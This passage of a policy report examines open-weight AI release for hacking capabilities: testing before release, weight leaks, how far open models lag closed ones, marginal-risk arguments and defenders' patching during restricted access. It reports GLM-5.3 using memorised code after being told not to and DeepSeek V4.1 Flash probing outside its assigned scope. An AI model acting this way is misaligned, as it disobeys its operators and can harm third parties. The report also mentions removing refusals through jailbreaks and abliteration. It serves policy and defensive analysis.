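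Mistral did repeat some tests, including the one on refusals. It used harmful requests from JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which are public collections, and the published model refused 96.6% of the hacking requests. That is a good result for people who use the model as Mistral supplies it, but the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker can remove the refusals. GLM-5.3 refused 87% in Mistral's comparison, but Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards most of the time.

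The most important tests to repeat were those of the less restricted version and of harmful fine-tuning, because they provide the best evidence of what people can do with published weights. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing after changes to the training or the release method. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised details of its safety tests. Those details would be much more useful if they included which version was used in each test.

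Mistral also had only about two days between the end of training and the release, if the three weeks of training started when the preview did. That was enough time to rerun automatic benchmarks, but hardly enough for a government agency to repeat three weeks of work.

A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the weights at the start of the closed period and saving any improvements for the next release. It could also give testers a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. Outsiders could then check that the weights had stayed the same by comparing this hash with the hash of the published file.

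Freezing has a commercial downside, though. The extra training let Mistral claim first place among open-weight models instead of releasing one clearly behind GLM-5.3, which scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A developer unwilling to give up such gains could finish training and then hold a second, shorter closed period for the final version.

### Leaked and deleted weights

A developer can lose control of a model's weights even if it first gives them only to a limited number of approved people. Meta released LLaMA this way in February 2023, and according to press reports, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan about a week later. Meta could still refuse new applicants, but it could no longer decide who had the model.

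One careless or dishonest recipient is enough to cause such a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 recipients, it is about 63%. Vetting recipients more carefully reduces the risk, but a developer that keeps adding recipients should expect a leak eventually.

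The developer could also mark each recipient's copy differently to trace a leak to its source. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks that can identify weights even after someone has modified them, though a determined person can defeat the watermarks. The risk of being caught may deter some recipients from leaking the weights, but marking doesn't recover copies that have already leaked.

Developers have also tried to withdraw models after releasing them openly. In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and removed it shortly afterwards, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and posted copies. The team could still run the test, but it could no longer withdraw the model if it failed.

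Popular models can spread widely. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. Many of those downloads were probably automated or repeated, but deleting the page would still leave many copies in use.

A developer that discovers a serious problem after releasing the weights can ask hosting sites to remove copies, publish a corrected version and warn the people most at risk. It can also look for signs of misuse by examining public modified versions, or how people misuse similar models that other companies host. These measures are worth taking, but they depend on other people's cooperation.

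### Mistral's case for a tool that nobody can switch off

Mistral's main argument for open weights is that defenders should control their own tools. A company that runs Large 4 on its own computers decides which security work the model may do, and no provider can block a request or close its account. According to ITPro, Mistral argues that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models' filters can block. It also points out that attackers can jailbreak those models, so the filters may hold back defenders more than attackers.

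Independent tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis support the complaint about filters. The preview of Large 4 scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, because both refused some of the work. The makers of those two models give verified security professionals versions that refuse less, so an approved defender might see a smaller difference. But approval takes time, and KIberblick mentions a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source program for the program's own maintainer.

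Open weights also protect users from orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline. In August, Mistral started offering GLM-5.3 to its own customers, according to Cybernews. Once Mistral has the weights, it can keep running that model even if Z.AI goes bankrupt or the Chinese government objects.

Mistral makes money from this independence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed American executives' warnings about AI as self-serving. His own position could also be called self-serving, though that doesn't make it wrong.

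A more serious objection is that attackers benefit too, because nobody can switch off a criminal's copy any more than a power company's. KIberblick argues that the release of GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because the smallest compressed version takes up 217 GB and anyone who could afford suitable hardware could already have paid $20 for API access. That is a fair point about cost, but the provider can monitor and close an API customer's account, and a serious attacker would pay a good deal to avoid that.

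The argument also doesn't require the developer to publish the weights. Mistral could license them privately to power companies, hospitals and government agencies, which could then keep running the model whatever happened to Mistral. This would exclude small organisations and independent researchers, and each licence would increase the risk of a leak. Private licensing might still be preferable to an open release if the model is far better at hacking than anything else available.

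Many small organisations would not run Large 4 themselves. Its compressed version needs four of Nvidia's expensive B200 or B300 chips, so a small hospital would probably use it through a hosting company, which could cut off access just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Open weights would still help the hospital because it could move to another host and keep using the same model. This was not possible with Fable 5, which became unavailable through Anthropic's cloud partners as well.

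Users who run a model independently also have to install fixes themselves, so defenders who choose open weights for critical work should assign someone to do this.

### A checklist for publishing

A developer should be able to answer these questions before it publishes the weights. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release should check the answers.

1. Has training finished, and did every important test use the exact file that the developer will publish? If not, the developer should repeat the tests.
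2. Has a skilled team tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, by fine-tuning and by other means? The developer should record in advance what skills, money and time it expects attackers to have.
3. How does the most dangerous version compare with a threshold that the developer set before it saw the results? A comparison with other open models is useful too, but it shouldn't be the only one.
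4. Which safeguards are part of the weights? The developer shouldn't count filters, monitoring or account checks that stay on its servers.
5. Did outside partners test a version with few restrictions, and did they have time to test the final weights as well?
6. What did the developer learn from real use, and how much of the misuse would it have missed because people were waiting for the weights?
7. Do the maintainers of affected software know about the flaws the model found, and have they had time to repair the most serious ones?
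8. Would private licences or continued API access give legitimate users most of what they need?
9. Will the developer publish its safety results, including the failures, with a hash of the version it tested?
10. Who can postpone or cancel the release, and do customers know that this might happen? At launch, the developer can promise a decision on a certain date instead of promising the weights. If it then decides against publishing, it can keep the model behind an API, release a weaker model or withdraw it completely, and refund customers who paid because they expected the weights.

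## How soon a competitor's comparable model appears

Restricting a model keeps its capabilities from attackers only while they can't get something similar elsewhere. If another developer publishes a comparable model, one that performs about as well on the restricted capability, attackers can download it and ignore the first developer's tiers and identity checks. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and a downloadable model reaching it. Recent estimates range from three to ten months, partly because researchers have measured different things.

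### What makes two models comparable

Two models are comparable for this purpose only if they can do the same dangerous task. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it reported that the model outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Baptista and Chen. If these figures, which all come from Z.AI, are right, the models are comparable at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

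Both models also need the same tools and budget for a fair comparison. Z.AI ran a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added 66 tasks for Mythos 5 but only 25 for GLM-5.3, so the models looked closer at two hours than at six.

Tools can matter more than the choice of model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how accurately models found a common flaw in websites. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, so the two set-ups differed from each other far more than the better one differed from GLM-5.2. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

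Testers should remove safeguards wherever users can remove them, as they should before an open release. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it refuses less, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

Whether to test the closed model with its safeguards on or off depends on the question. A developer that wants to know how much capability a restricted tier withholds should test with them off, since that is roughly what vetted users get. But a criminal with an ordinary account gets the model with its safeguards on, so a somewhat weaker open-weight model may already be more useful to them.

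How reliably a model succeeds matters as well as its best result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

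A less reliable model may be good enough for an attacker who can retry without penalty. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success, which is as good as one attempt with the better models. But "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, the first failure might alert the security team, which would make the less reliable model much less useful. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

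Finally, a weaker model can make up for some of its weaknesses if it is cheap enough to run many times. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

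### Measurements of the lag

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured general capability for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

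"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required its estimated score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The difference between the two averages is weak evidence that open-weight developers have slowed down, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the other only five months. Both averages may also understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models.

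AISI compared the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website. The easiest tasks needed only a general technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

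AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had far fewer simulated networks than tasks.

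Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its estimate for 2026 may be slightly too long, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had general capabilities similar to those of a model from December 2025 and hacking capabilities similar to those of one from February 2026. A model's lag can therefore differ by capability. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that NIST put it around four months behind the leading US systems.

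| Source | Capability | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
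| AISI | Hacking | Leading models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, reported by AsiaOne | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic's later test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench partly answers that question. GLM-5.3 completed 50 attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On that test, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general access had a downloadable equivalent after about four months.

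Anthropic may seem an unreliable judge because it sells closed models and benefits if people worry about open ones. But the result also implies that its restrictions on Mythos Preview gained less time than it might have liked.

### How close the models look

Other researchers have compared scores without converting them into months, and their results vary widely. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed. It refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

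*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was about eight months before GLM-5.3, so Irregular's results may imply a longer lag than NIST's.

A company called Vals found a much smaller gap. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that Vals built two simulated company networks and counted how many objectives each model achieved. GPT-6 Sol, in a restricted configuration from OpenAI's Daybreak programme, scored about 81% overall, and a DeepSeek model scored 73%. In the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek achieved 21. If the overall percentages are simple averages of the two networks, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% to GPT-6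 Sol's 75%.

Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker could therefore make between 6 and 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol.

Open-weight models got the top scores in a November test by the Israeli company A Security. The company built new websites with 14 hidden flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training, and used each model to run the same team of four AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, beat either of them.

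Differences in scoring explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Irregular counted completed attacks, while Vals gave credit for each objective, so a model that achieves two thirds of the objectives and then gets stuck does well with Vals but fails with Irregular. Long attacks also magnify small differences between models. If one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, the first completes a 20-step attack 36% of the time and the second only 12%. This probably also explains why AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on its short tasks.

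The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because an open-weight model can be ahead of what most people can buy but well behind what a vetted customer can use. A Security tested no Anthropic models, and commercial models may refuse some of the work. Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra.

Some benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, but the model had often memorised the original code. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models did the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour open-weight models, but it makes scores a weaker guide to how well a model can find flaws in unfamiliar software.

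Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.AI's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and others. Tenzai's own skill surely helped, and an amateur with the same models might have found very little.

For now, a developer restricting a hacking capability can probably expect a downloadable model to match it on short tasks in four to seven months. Matching it on long attacks that must work the first time will probably take longer. The lag could change quickly, since most of these estimates depend on a handful of models.

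### A cyber lag says nothing about biology

AISI warns against applying its estimate to other capabilities. This warning matters most for biology, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen could do far more harm than most hacking tools.

The lag may be longer in biology than in hacking, partly because hacking is unusually easy to practise. A developer can let a model attempt thousands of attacks, check automatically which ones work, and reward those. Practical biology needs materials, equipment and time. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data more easily than they can remove hacking skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

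However, the lag on biology tests has sometimes been shorter. On the practical biology test that Zhang describes, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored close to OpenAI's o3, which was only about six weeks older. That is one test of knowledge and troubleshooting, and a good score doesn't mean a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems, so expert-level tests may no longer separate the best models from the rest.

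Safeguards can differ by field as well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it used for comparison. A developer therefore needs a separate measurement for biology, and shouldn't relax its biology safeguards just because an open-weight model has caught up at hacking.

### The marginal-risk argument

Restricting a model may prevent very little harm if a comparable one is already available for download, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss suggested. What matters is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools.

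In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, written for the debate about open weights. The assessor identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and considers the existing defences against it. They then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had left some out.

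The framework discourages people from treating a model as dangerous just because it can explain something also found in a library book. It also requires a developer that claims its model adds nothing to specify the threat and show that the alternative is about as useful for carrying it out.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, made a marginal-risk argument against the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. After reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research that led to the order, he concluded that the research revealed no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, the Los Angeles Times reported. If he was right, the order deprived defenders of a good tool without hindering attackers, who could use the other models.

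His argument is a strong criticism of the reasons that have become public, since other models could probably have done what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. It does less to show that Fable 5 posed no additional danger, because a more thorough jailbreak might have unlocked abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5 and that no open-weight model had. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking that month, performed like closed models from the previous November and February.

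A rival model may also be weaker at the step that matters. Lawfare describes an evaluation in which the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at discovering and exploiting flaws. The most serious outcome in another test, ExploitBench, is the model running code of its choice on the target. Kimi 2.5's successor, Kimi K3, never did this in the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did it in 20 on average. Anyone who treated Kimi K3 as equivalent to those models would have greatly underestimated the effect of restricting them.

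Even if the two models are equally capable, a second supplier can make misuse easier and more widespread. Some people who would misuse a hosted model would never bother to set up a large open-weight one. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because hosting companies now sell cheap access to open-weight models. It also applies mainly to casual attackers.

Developers can also use each other as an excuse. In December 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with no sign of prior safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that this would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, since dangerous models would exist anyway. DeepSeek could then make the same argument about the Americans' next release. If each release is only 5% more dangerous than the best available alternative, ten releases raise the danger by 63%. Fixed thresholds help because they don't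 rise when a competitor passes them.

The developer's own model may also have faults that the rival's model lacks. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported flaws outside the part of the website it was supposed to examine in at least 4.5% of cases, while the other models did so in under 2.5%. This wouldn't matter to an attacker, but a company testing its own systems could find that the model had attacked someone else's. Similarly, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used memorised code after Irregular had told it not to. Two models with the same hacking score can differ widely in how well they follow instructions, so a competitor's release is no reason for a developer to skip testing its own model.

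The marginal-risk argument is still right in some cases. If a downloadable model does the same task about as reliably and cheaply, and anyone can remove its safeguards, then refusing the task mostly hurts defenders. A developer should be willing to relax its restrictions on that task, but keep them on tasks the downloadable model can't do yet.

### Safety policies that allow for competitors

Several developers have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. The clauses differ mainly in what the developer must do before relaxing its safeguards.

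OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

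The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor may be easy to meet. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any filter on a hosted model is more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is far more important, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant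 lead over its competitors.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that whether the company adopts its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause sets no test for deciding when others have fallen short, which gives Google a good deal of freedom. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A comparable model from another developer could therefore take Meta's model below the threshold without any change to the policy.

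Such clauses are reasonable in principle, because a policy that ignores what other developers release would eventually restrict things that anyone can download. But a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to conclude that a competitor has caught up. A better clause would name the task, require a test of both models with the same tools and budget, and have someone outside the company check the result. It would also apply only to the capability tested.

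The clause should also distinguish between a competitor's closed model and a downloadable one. A closed model may be available to attackers today, but its developer can still withdraw it. Suppose a company had relaxed its own safeguards on 10 June 2026 because the public could already use Fable 5. Two days later, Fable 5 was offline, so the company would no longer have had that reason. It could have reversed the change that evening if it had only loosened a filter on its own servers, but if it had published its weights, its model would have remained available to everyone.

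A rival's closed model can justify at most a step the developer can reverse. Publishing weights needs a stronger reason, such as a comparable model whose weights people have already downloaded and nobody can recall.

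## What defenders have done with closed periods

A closed period can do lasting good even if everyone knows that a comparable model will be downloadable within months, because defenders can use the time to repair software flaws. Attackers can't use a repaired flaw after the weights are out, even with a better model, whereas a filter protects people only while the model stays behind it.

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, named this idea the "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* defines it as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues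 had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They wanted society to work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

The buffer's usefulness depends on the work people do during it. Lawfare compares restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gave people time to develop, produce and distribute vaccines. For hacking, the buffer currently seems to last about four to seven months. In that time, defenders have to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed on other people's computers.

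### From a discovered flaw to a repaired computer

Someone has to discover a flaw and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers write a fix and release it, and users install it. AI has made discovery much faster, but the other four steps still depend heavily on people.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, recalls in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects were until recently known mostly as "unwanted slop". Having a model write a plausible report takes almost no effort, but a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Newer models help because they can often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

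Fixes take longer. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software companies, records when it reports each flaw and publishes an advisory once the company has shipped a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to measure the delay. Before Anthropic gave a group of large, mostly American technology firms a powerful model for finding flaws, the firms fixed only 28% of the reported flaws within 90 days. The geometric mean of the time from report to fix, which limits the influence of a few very slow fixes, was about 109 days.

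At that speed, a company that received a report on the first day of a four-month closed period would ship its fix less than two weeks before the end. Companies probably fix their most dangerous flaws faster, but a closed period of a few weeks is too short for most fixes. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If the maintainers first heard about those flaws that day, they had two weeks before anyone could download the model.

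The remaining delay is the patch gap, the time between a developer writing a fix and users installing it. It is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw that was fixed, and work out how to attack anyone who still has the old version. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), notes that this used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly disclosed flaws.

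Xiao and colleagues tested how well AI models could do the same work, starting with 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. They gave the model the change to the code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and test versions of the program from before and after the fix. The model had no access to the internet or Mozilla's private notes. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, wrote 8 working exploits on its own. It also wrote 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, without the source code. Each Windows attack gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

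Mozilla took a median of 19 days to get Firefox fixes from its public code repository into a release. During that time, attackers could study a fix that ordinary users could not yet install. Once released, fixes reach Firefox users faster than users of most software, because Firefox downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. Xiao and colleagues say that companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in business software.

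The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and a real attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But Anthropic's publicly available models could also write some exploits with their safeguards switched off. Anyone can switch off the safeguards of an open-weight model, so after the closed period, a flaw that a company has fixed but whose fix customers haven't installed may be more dangerous than one nobody has found.

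### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Given a program and a short instruction, the model could read the code, guess where it might fail, test those guesses and return a report with a working exploit. According to Mosk, Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for hacking, and this ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

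Twelve launch partners got access through Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

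Anthropic wanted the partners to secure their own products and important open-source software before similar models spread. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Mozilla had begun this sort of work with an older model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. With Mythos Preview and other models, Mozilla then found and fixed what it called an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs.

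In one of those bugs, an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the space Firefox had reserved for a number. Automated tools that feed random inputs to a program had missed it for years. Other bugs were in the sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mozilla notes that an attacker could use these only after breaking into the sandboxed part of the browser through a separate flaw. Fixing them still helps, because an attack that needs several flaws fails if any one of them is gone.

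Mozilla also started publishing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, according to Xiao and colleagues. This may matter more in the long run than any single fix, because it shortens the wait for every future one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected reports from other partners. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and this helped them choose which minor flaws to fix. Amazon Web Services said the model helped it strengthen code it had already tested heavily.

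The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. They had already run several other AI scanners on curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result still suggests that older models could have found some of the flaws that partners discovered with Mythos Preview.

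Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. It warns that higher spending on the search may explain some of the increase. It was much more confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance at writing exploits, where the model scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

### Thirteen firms with access

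Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to separate the effect of access from everything else happening in 2026. His study, published in November, compares the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic already barred companies controlled from China from using its models, so these firms could never have joined Glasswing.

He counted the flaws that each firm disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026. If disclosures were rising everywhere, they should have grown by about the same proportion in both groups, so any additional growth among the Glasswing firms would be the effect of access. To check this assumption, he reran the analysis as if Glasswing had begun a year earlier, and found no effect.

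With access, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison implied. That was 36 more per firm each month, on top of a previous average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose the most, by about 150%, and accounted for roughly 23 of the additional 36. A firm's own security staff went from finding about 4 flaws a month to finding 32.

Comparing the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China gives a much smaller increase of about 40%, and that estimate is statistically weaker. These 26 firms are more similar to the Glasswing firms, but the lower figure doesn't show that 120% is an exaggeration, because this comparison covers only the early months. It stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined in June, and the increase seems to have grown over time. Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were only about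 27% higher in their first month of access and 68% higher in their second, which averages fairly close to 40%.

The 26 firms could also use good American models that were unavailable in China, and some might have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations with access from the start. Either would make the effect of Mythos Preview look smaller than it was.

The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK disclosed more flaws than any other firms in the group, and they have little in common with Microsoft or JPMorganChase. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that disclosure practices changed around the launch. When he limited the comparison to the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the increase was about 90%.

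Anthropic also chose firms with large security teams and gave them credits to spend on the model. The study therefore measures how rich, capable companies fared with a powerful model and a reason to use it. A hospital with two technicians might have found many problems but not had time to fix them.

### Why disclosures are not repairs

A company usually publishes a flaw together with a fix, so 36 more disclosures probably mean nearly 36 more available fixes. Mosk had no data on how many customers installed the fixes, and he says his results concern what companies disclosed and fixed, not how secure the software is in use.

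The companies didn't seem to slow down as their workload grew. They fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The volunteers and companies that distribute Linux also kept up. Their median time to pass on a fix stayed at one day.

But both measurements cover only flaws that companies fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. The 13 firms' additional disclosures amount to only about 470 a month. The larger number covers other partners too, which explains some of the difference, but a large backlog probably built up. If companies hadn't cleared it by the time GLM-5.3 became downloadable in August, anyone with that model could look for the same flaws.

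Mosk also studied outside bug hunters, who search companies' software for flaws and are often paid for each valid report. None of them had access to Mythos Preview. He followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. They were just as likely to be active in any given month, so they seem to have switched to other companies' software rather than stopped looking for flaws.

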